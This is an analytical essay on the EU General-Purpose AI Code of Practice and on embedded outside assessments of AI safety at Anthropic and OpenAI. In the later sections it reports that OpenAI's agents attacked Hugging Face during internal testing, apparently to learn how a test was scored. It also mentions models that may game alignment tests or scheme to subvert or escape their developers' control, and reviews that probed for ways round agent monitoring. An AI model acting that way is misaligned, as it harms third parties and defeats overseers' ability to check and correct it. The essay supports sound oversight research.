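The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, picked 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says they were selected for expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests. Nine of the 13 wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and a co-founder of Britain's AI Safety Institute, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI.

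In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the chairs brought expertise and independence. They were weaker on representativeness because they were appointed by officials rather than by the people AI might harm. Companies and civil society groups could comment on the drafts but not vote on them.

The AI Office received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Around 1,000 stakeholders had joined the working groups, so about a third of them responded to the second draft if each response came from a different participant. The chairs said the comments led to "substantial changes", but these totals don't show whose comments led to them. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that they might not have reached some of the passages they had left unchanged, so a group whose objection had no visible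 effect couldn't tell whether they had rejected it or not got to it yet.

Commenters had little time. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and the European Commission wanted written comments by noon on 28 November. The comment period for the second draft ran from 19 December to 15 January, including Christmas, according to NQA's *EU*. Commenters had 19 days for the third. A small charity may have only one person to review the texts of all four working groups, which a large company can divide among specialists.

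Model providers also had their own meetings, starting with a workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). With the third draft, the Commission offered dedicated workshops to providers and member states. The chairs planned to invite civil society groups and businesses that build on the models to further workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

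A reasonable argument for hearing providers separately is that they know what a test costs and would have to carry it out. In Chile, the forestry scheme that companies and campaigners negotiated together did best. But meeting the chairs early also gives companies a chance to frame the problem before their critics have a draft to respond to.

### Complaints from both sides

Technology trade bodies still saw "serious issues" in the third draft, including its copyright and transparency rules and its "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the chairs had considerably weakened the safeguards since the first draft by narrowing the range of risks and apparently cutting back protections for whistleblowers. It also thought the Code drew largely on what companies already did or had promised elsewhere,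 which would make the Code less strict than its length suggests.

The third draft had no key performance indicators, which are measurable targets that would have helped outsiders judge compliance. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version.

Both sides can keep objecting to a text while it moves steadily towards one of them, which is roughly what the Ada Lovelace Institute believed was happening. Complaints from both sides therefore don't prove that the chairs found a fair middle. Following a single rule through the drafts is more informative.

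### External evaluation, draft by draft

The rule on outside testing was arguably the most contentious in the Code, according to Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. The Act itself left the choice to developers. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes both its preamble and the chairs' first attempt to go further:

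| Text | What developers must do | How they can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, preamble | Test models adversarially, through internal or independent external testing | Choose internal testing |
| First draft, November 2024 | Ensure "sufficient" independent expert testing before deployment, for example by the AI Office and third parties | Argue about what is sufficient |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release; facilitate exploratory ones afterwards | Show that the model is sufficiently safe |
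| Final text, July 2025 | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to internal tests | Show that the model is similarly safe to an accepted one, or search for evaluators and fail to appoint any |

Despite its complaints, the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the third draft for making it harder for companies to exempt themselves, so not every revision weakened the rule.

Soder and Oueslati wanted the final text to go further and make outside assessment the default. They argued that testers have so much freedom in choosing their methods that a company testing its own model can bias the outcome. EU law already requires third-party checks on syringes and boilers. They added that a small European business can't demand assurances from a large American developer, so it has to accept the model without them. Opponents could reply that the Act allows internal testing and that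 there are few qualified evaluators. Soder and Oueslati accepted that the market was young, and proposed an exemption for developers that couldn't find a qualified assessor in a four-week search.

The chairs adopted a rule close to this one. Under Appendix 3.5 of the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a developer may go without external evaluators if it can't appoint any despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days (four working weeks). The resemblance doesn't prove that Soder and Oueslati persuaded the chairs, who may have had the same idea or heard it from others.

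The final text is also much more specific about what evaluators should get. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should have enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most risks. The developer may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions in advance. Evaluators must be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management, and they keep control over publishing their findings, subject to any confidentiality agreement.

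The rule's scope also narrowed. The third draft called for outside assessments of systemic risk, including model tests, but Appendix 3.5 covers only model tests. An evaluator could therefore find that a model can carry out a cyberattack without examining whether the company's plan for containing it makes sense.

Developers could abuse both exemptions. A developer can skip outside testing if a new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a "safe reference model" and there is no other reason to think it more dangerous. The reference model can be one that was already on sale when the Code came out, even if no outsider had ever tested it. The developer makes this judgement itself but must justify it to the AI Office. To use the other exemption, a developer could offer evaluators such poor terms that none accepts, then report that its search had failed. It would still have to take the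 extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Overall, the final rule is stronger than the first draft's because an outsider can tell much more easily whether a company has kept it, but it covers less than the third draft's. A bad result from an evaluator doesn't automatically stop a release in any of these versions. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It also chooses the evaluator, which is the practice that went so badly in Gujarat.

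### Who signed

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, also includes Cohere and IBM. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

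More companies signed than theory would predict for strict rules written by outsiders. xAI accepted only the chapter with the heaviest safety duties. But the law probably explains most of the participation. A developer that stays out of an ordinary voluntary scheme avoids its burdens, whereas Meta, which did not sign, still has to comply with the Act and must find another way to prove that it does. This gave the Code's drafters a bargaining advantage that the founders of the Forest Stewardship Council lacked.

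If the signatories would have signed almost any code, the chairs could perhaps have asked for more. Meta's refusal suggests that there was a limit to what companies would accept, but it doesn't show how many others were close to refusing.

### What the Commission can do

The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties had applied to new models for a year by then.

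The Act also makes the penalty, S, very large. It allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A 1 per cent chance of that fine is an expected loss of €6 million, several times the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53.

The chance of detection, p, is more doubtful. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and change its hiring rules to attract leading technical staff. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties. But the Act presumes that any model trained with computing power above a set threshold poses systemic risk, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. Supervising them all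 would leave less time for the most dangerous models.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see a similar shortage of expertise and money. They also warn that the Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office in ways that could delay action against AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). An agent can cause damage while the regulators settle which of them is responsible.

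The AI Office may also have little time to examine the safety evidence before a developer releases a model, though it can act afterwards. Under the Code, the developer must hand over its full safety report by the time of release, and may get another 15 business days if it supplies an interim report.

The chairs' influence ended when the text was finished. They recommended a review about every two years with independent experts, and a secure channel for whistleblowers, but could not require either. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. This gives companies a regular forum for discussing what the rules mean, and outsiders would need one too for their influence to last beyond the drafting.

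### The Code beside two company frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code and kept their own frameworks, so readers can compare the rules outsiders wrote for them with the rules they wrote for themselves. The table covers how strict the rules are, not how the companies behave.

| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Required before release, with two exemptions | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Review of some risk reports; yearly review of procedure |
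| Incident reporting | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Internal channel for employees' concerns | Anonymous internal channels, with protection from retaliation |
| Changing the rules | Company may revise its framework, but must give reasons and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days | Company decides; must announce if it relaxes safeguards because of a rival | Board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; company publishes a list of changes |
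| Sanctions | None in the Code itself; the Commission can enforce the Act | None that outsiders can impose | None that outsiders can impose |

The Code is stricter in every row, though the difference is least clear in the third. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model and record any breaches. They can still rewrite a framework without permission. Under this rule, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause, provided that it explained the change and its framework still met the Code's other standards.

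The Code adds most in incident reporting. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company's internal channel helps an employee who notices a problem, but victims and authorities learn nothing from it.

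These duties apply throughout a model's life, including development. Under that wording, a developer would have to report a break-in during testing, like the one at Hugging Face, to the AI Office within five days. The Commission's interpretation of the Act would determine whether the duty covers a model that isn't yet on sale in Europe. The reports go to officials, not the public, so they help enforcement more than credibility.

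AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the Code for requiring companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, when several had published no framework. But companies have to publish these summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Developers and their critics will probably disagree about how much is necessary.

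### Two clubs for AI companies

Outside participation in AI has produced much softer rules when no law backs it. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped found the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, in 2016. It brings companies together with academics, media organisations and civil society groups, whereas the Frontier Model Forum admits only developers.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
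|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Companies and outside groups, through the board | Developers |
| Main outputs | Guidance on topics such as synthetic media and releasing large models | Technical reports, research funding, sharing of safety information among members |
| Checks on members | Mostly members' own accounts of how they apply the guidance | No routine inspection by outsiders |
| Sanctions | Little beyond damage to reputation | Little beyond damage to reputation |

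The two bodies differ in who votes but barely in enforcement. In both, the probability of detecting a violation (p) and the penalty for it (S) are close to zero, so theory predicts that a company will follow the guidance only when that suits it. Neither body sends assessors into its member companies, as the Global Network Initiative does, and critics found even that initiative too weak.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it supported dialogue between companies and civil society but said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw civil society's role within the Partnership shrinking. By then, Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to agree on because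 its members included companies selling such technology.

Access Now's complaint is limited evidence because it comes from one member that could not have seen every change inside the companies. It does fit MSI Integrity's finding that outside groups can sit on a board for years without being able to get companies to accept a strong rule. Access Now could raise concerns with the companies as a member and draw public attention by resigning, but neither obliged a company to do anything.

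In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including the Partnership, to find out why they recommend involving outsiders in building AI. The reasons included rebalancing power, anticipating risks and making public scrutiny easier. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them, and found that in practice companies consulted people mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers or complying with rules.

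Most of the 130 people surveyed came from an online pool of research participants, and few are likely to work on the most advanced models. Kallina and colleagues also didn't compare companies before and after they read the guidance, so the guidance may have had some effect that the survey missed. But their results are a reason not to assume that consulting people gives them influence.

### The committee that writes the standards

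The Code may be temporary. Its drafters described it as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard, a set of detailed rules that European standards bodies write to support a law. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act relies heavily on such standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for much of the work on them.

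National standards bodies send delegations to the committee and cast the votes. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part through recognised European associations, but those associations cannot vote. Unlike the Code's chairs, the experts are allowed to have financial interests, and many work for companies that will have to follow the standard. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's involvement could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

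A campaign group can offer an expert to its national delegation, but someone has to pay for that person's time over several years. If a charity with five employees assigns one of them to standards for a day a week, that takes 4 per cent of its staff time. The same commitment takes 0.004 per cent of staff time at a company with 5,000 employees, which can also afford to send an expert to every related committee.

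The number of committees and documents makes this worse. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. Even large companies are unsure which ones to follow, and a small group has little chance of reading them all. Two of the report's ten outside advisers held standards jobs at Microsoft, and Google's charitable arm funded the report. These ties illustrate that large technology companies can afford to specialise in standards, though they don't discredit the report.

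Public money for travel and salaries would help small groups more than another invitation to comment. Longer deadlines would too, but they would delay technical rules for AI that already risk being out of date when they appear. A cheaper alternative would be to let groups share one well-informed representative, but they would need to agree on what that person should say. That may be difficult for groups with different concerns, such as a trade union and a group worried about human extinction.

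### Text, signatures and conduct

There is fairly good evidence that having outside chairs write the Code, rather than companies, changed its text. The chairs required outside testing, although the Act didn't and industry objected, and they set incident-reporting deadlines that OpenAI and Anthropic had not set for themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Code requires extensive measures against malicious misuse, which the Act covers relatively little. It is harder to tell which outsiders were responsible, because several of the chairs had worked on AI safety for years and might have written similar rules without comments from civil society.

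The Code can also serve as a benchmark for companies that didn't sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with the Code's rules on evaluators. Critics can now cite a written standard that several leading developers have accepted, instead of one the critics wrote themselves.

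Nobody has shown that including outsiders attracted any signatures. The threat of enforcement is a simpler explanation for them, and the developers at Seoul signed much looser commitments with no defined role for civil society.

Evidence about conduct is weaker still. Researchers could learn something from the year between the two starting dates, August 2025 to August 2026, when signatories had promised to use external evaluators but the Commission couldn't yet punish them for failing to. If signatories gave evaluators more time and better access that year than before, the promise itself may have had some effect. If the improvement came only after August 2026, the threat of enforcement probably mattered more. Researchers would need evaluators' own records to find out, and they would have few companies to compare. Meta is the most obvious one that refused to sign.

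## Outside assessors inside AI companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

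OpenAI's response suggests that the Accord leaves a lot to the companies. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said this supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It had picked the four itself and agreed on different terms with each. If that satisfies the Accord, a signatory can choose its own assessor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there, and negotiate what the assessor may see. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord. That person could ask for more, but the companies' promises under the Accord are not legally binding.

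OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access close to that of its own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the usual practice, in which evaluators test a version of the model remotely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo later became one of OpenAI's four assessors.

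Working inside the company matters most when the risk depends on the company's own systems. Developers now use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and monitoring software to flag harmful behaviour by those agents. Whether the monitoring works depends on what the agents have permission to do, how much of their activity the software covers, and how staff respond to its warnings. A developer could build a copy of the system for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would have trouble telling whether it matched the original. On-site work can also be more secure, since nobody has to send login details for an unreleased model over the internet.

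### Three short visits

In March 2026, the nonprofit METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to look for ways around the company's agent monitoring. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. The assessor found previously unknown weaknesses, although the visit covered only part of the monitoring. Anthropic later invited METR back.

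OpenAI allowed a similar review from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that these researchers also found weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

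OpenAI received a 61-page report on the review. The public got a broad summary ten weeks after the visit ended, and OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from it. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. The review may well have made OpenAI's systems safer, but it gave outsiders little new evidence for judging the company's claims.

That same summer, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

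The assessors also had far too much to read. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three people reading for six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each item. The assessors gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and warned in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

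The inquiry still produced public findings that would have been less credible coming from OpenAI alone. METR concluded, for example, that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. But the investigators relied on what OpenAI gave them, and had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts because the first was limited. They would have had trouble noticing anything missing from both sets.

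### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In early October, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decided what the public learned about their safety incidents. Assessors can change that only if they are free to publish. A Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared that reports would leak trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open to negotiation.

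On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. It chose METR and Apollo, along with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the lab's terms. Apollo's terms appear partly in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and partly in press reports, including UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers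 to assess AI safety*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds protocols for the whole programme, including cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
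| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models undermine their developers' control | OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat |
| Access | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed code, data, training records and model versions | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
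| Conversations with staff | Encouraged | Mainly with employees OpenAI has approved | With researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may publicly dispute their use | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
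| Conflicts of interest | Assessors must have no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially; METR's other work with Anthropic is kept separate | OpenAI's general protocols | No payment from OpenAI, which screens staff for conflicts |

METR has different terms at each company. At OpenAI it will look for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developers intended, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that METR will set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. But as Mother Jones points out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October.

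Goodfire's role is harder to classify as independent assessment. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which seems fair. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could reduce harm without giving outsiders better reason to believe OpenAI.

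Anthropic doesn't give every assessor the freedom it gives METR. It has planned three tiers of access. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review. Readers therefore need to know which tier an outside group was in when it reviewed an Anthropic report.

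### What Altman had promised

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge Amodei had made for Anthropic. The four assessors' terms fall well short of that standard, and Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

The restrictions on talking to staff show the gap most clearly. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack, where its staff discuss their work. Slack messages might reveal, for example,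 that engineers thought a test was worthless, even if the official records show only that it took place.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that the monitoring software failed for a weekend. Apollo could check the logs, but if the failure fell outside the period it may examine, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell the public that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't disclose the failure itself.

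It is reasonable to check informal remarks, because the engineer could be mistaken or describing a problem that someone else had already solved. OpenAI could have addressed that concern by giving itself a chance to correct errors before publication, as Charnock and colleagues propose. It didn't also need to require its own confirmation before publication when other evidence is unavailable.

The rule on internal-only models may matter more. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can't publish any results about it. The strongest argument for embedded assessment is that it covers dangers that arise before release, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. If Transluce finds its most alarming evidence in an internal model, the unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may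 act on it, but the public will read only about models already on sale.

OpenAI replied to its critics that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review. That may be true for those claims, but the promised employee-like access was valuable partly because it would have let assessors discover problems that nobody had thought to include among them.

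OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles the company set out ten days after Altman's pledge. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, as long as the assessor can publish after a fixed period even if the company hasn't fixed it. Otherwise, a company could keep a finding private by delaying the fix.

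Mother Jones objects to the whole programme, arguing that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what assessors can see. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for alleged copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.) Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to take this step voluntarily, but says the company hasn't kept Altman's promise. The two judgements are compatible, since the programme can improve on earlier practice and still fall short of what OpenAI promised.

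### Why assessors accept limited access

Apollo argued in September for employee-level access but accepted much less in November. It regards the pilot as a first step towards broader access rights. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, although the two sides haven't finalised the details. An assessor that refused every imperfect offer would learn nothing about OpenAI's systems and might lose its place to a less demanding rival.

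The danger is that this first step becomes the normal arrangement. OpenAI can already say that respected organisations have agreed to assess it, so it has less to gain from offering better terms next time. But terms have improved since the summer. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions after their July review, whereas Apollo and Transluce can now say how redactions affected their conclusions. Anthropic at first wanted more control but gave up any veto over METR's findings.

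Apollo considers its right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", essential to the agreement. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how much the refusals mattered. These rights discourage secrecy, because readers will learn when a company has withheld evidence.

How much readers can infer depends on how often companies redact for innocent reasons. Suppose one assessment in five finds a serious problem, and that OpenAI redacts important evidence from 90 per cent of those reports and from 30 per cent of the rest (these figures are illustrative). The chance that a redacted report came from an assessment with a serious problem is then

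(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The redaction doubles the chance that OpenAI is hiding a problem, but an innocent explanation is still more likely. If OpenAI redacted important evidence from only 10 per cent of the harmless reports, that chance would rise to about 69 per cent. Narrow redaction rules therefore help readers judge a report even when they can't see the missing text. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information", which is so broad that readers may learn little from a redaction made under it. An assessor can help by saying whether the missing evidence would have changed its conclusion.

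Assessors would also get better terms if they bargained together. Few organisations are qualified, and a company under pressure to show that outsiders have examined it needs at least some of them. If each negotiates alone, the company can hold out for the weakest terms that any of them will accept. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions at OpenAI, which will make different assessors' terms easier to compare. The standard would have more force if assessors refused to work under conditions that didn't meet it.

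### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. They recommend that developers start now with three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment.

| Question | Weaker options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
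|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | One narrow system | At least the three subjects above |
| How do they gather information? | Documents alone | Systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
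| What terms apply? | Terms settled case by case | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, or a statement that a review took place | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer to these recommendations than anything at OpenAI. It is ongoing, gives assessors access comparable to that of staff who do similar work, and lets them publish without a veto. Apollo and Transluce work at OpenAI for fixed periods on agreed subjects, so changes OpenAI makes after they leave could make their findings outdated. But OpenAI has a clearer route for complaints. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security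 Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly.

In all of these arrangements, a serious concern can go no further than a body within the company's own structure. Charnock and colleagues propose sending the worst unresolved cases to a government body, but only as embedded assessment matures. Until then, assessors can penalize a company mainly through publicity. Better access makes them more likely to detect problems, but the penalty still depends on how customers, employees and politicians react to the report.

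To reassure companies worried about their reputation, Charnock and colleagues suggest contracts that let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This would weaken the whole system because companies with bad results could leave, and the published reports would then make the industry look safer than it is. If a developer must have an exit clause, the assessor should at least be free to announce that the developer used it.

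Companies take a legal risk by letting assessors in. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. California's lawyers could presumably seek assessors' reports from OpenAI in the same way. A careful developer that invites assessors may therefore create evidence against itself and have more to disclose than one that keeps them out. Charnock and colleagues fear that this will discourage companies from volunteering or lead them to restrict assessors' access. Requiring every major developer to admit assessors would remove the advantage of refusing.

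### Too few people and no agreed test

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that big banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

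Apollo's team of six alone will have roughly 500 working days on site over four months. The three visits between March and August took at most about 65 in total, if every assessor attended every day. More time won't solve the problem of scale if the number of agents at companies grows faster than the number of assessors, but it should let Apollo read much more of the evidence itself than the Hugging Face investigators could.

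Bank examiners also have powers that METR lacks, since a bank can't choose its regulator's staff or tell them to leave after a critical report. Anthropic can presumably end its voluntary arrangement with METR, though doing so would somewhat damage its reputation. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security company, was enthusiastic about the agreement because companies so rarely volunteer for this kind of scrutiny. That is a good reason to praise Anthropic, but a scheme that depends on companies being unusually willing won't cover the developers that most need checking.

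Even a large team with strong powers would need a standard to check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without changing how they would behave elsewhere. A financial auditor can compare a bank balance with the company's accounts, but an AI assessor who reads every document may still have to rely on judgement to say whether a model is safe.

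Some of Apollo's four claims are easier to test than others. Its researchers can check whether models have attempted subversion during internal use by searching past records, although the search may miss a well-hidden attempt. Judging whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable is harder, because they have to predict how well OpenAI's safeguards would work against behaviour they may never have seen. A single verdict would hide that difference, so it would be better to report how strong the evidence is for each claim. Cotra's argument also supports publishing the evidence itself, because other researchers need to examine the methods to improve them.

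### Who assesses the assessors

METR took part in all three visits between March and August and now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. This lets it compare the two companies, but if its methods tend to miss a certain danger, both may appear free of it. Nobody yet repeats a sample of METR's work, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' work in Gujarat. Apollo and METR will both study alignment at OpenAI, which offers some protection, although they will look at different questions and possibly different models.

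An assessor may also be lenient with a company whose permission it needs. METR's reputation depends on access to the most advanced models as well as on candour, and Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets that access. Transluce reduces one pressure by refusing payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides workspace. Apollo has tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme against their developers, so it may examine systems that its own advice helped to shape. Its familiarity with those methods should help it ask better questions, but a second team without that history would be a useful check.

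An assessor that works for several developers depends less on any one of them, but each developer worries more about leaks. Anthropic generally withholds its model architecture from METR for this reason, though it tries to share details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors should have to wait before joining a competitor of the company they examined. They point to an American rule that makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. That rule addresses the risk that examiners will be lenient towards a bank in the hope of getting a job there, which is a separate problem from leaks but one that AI schemes also need to prevent.

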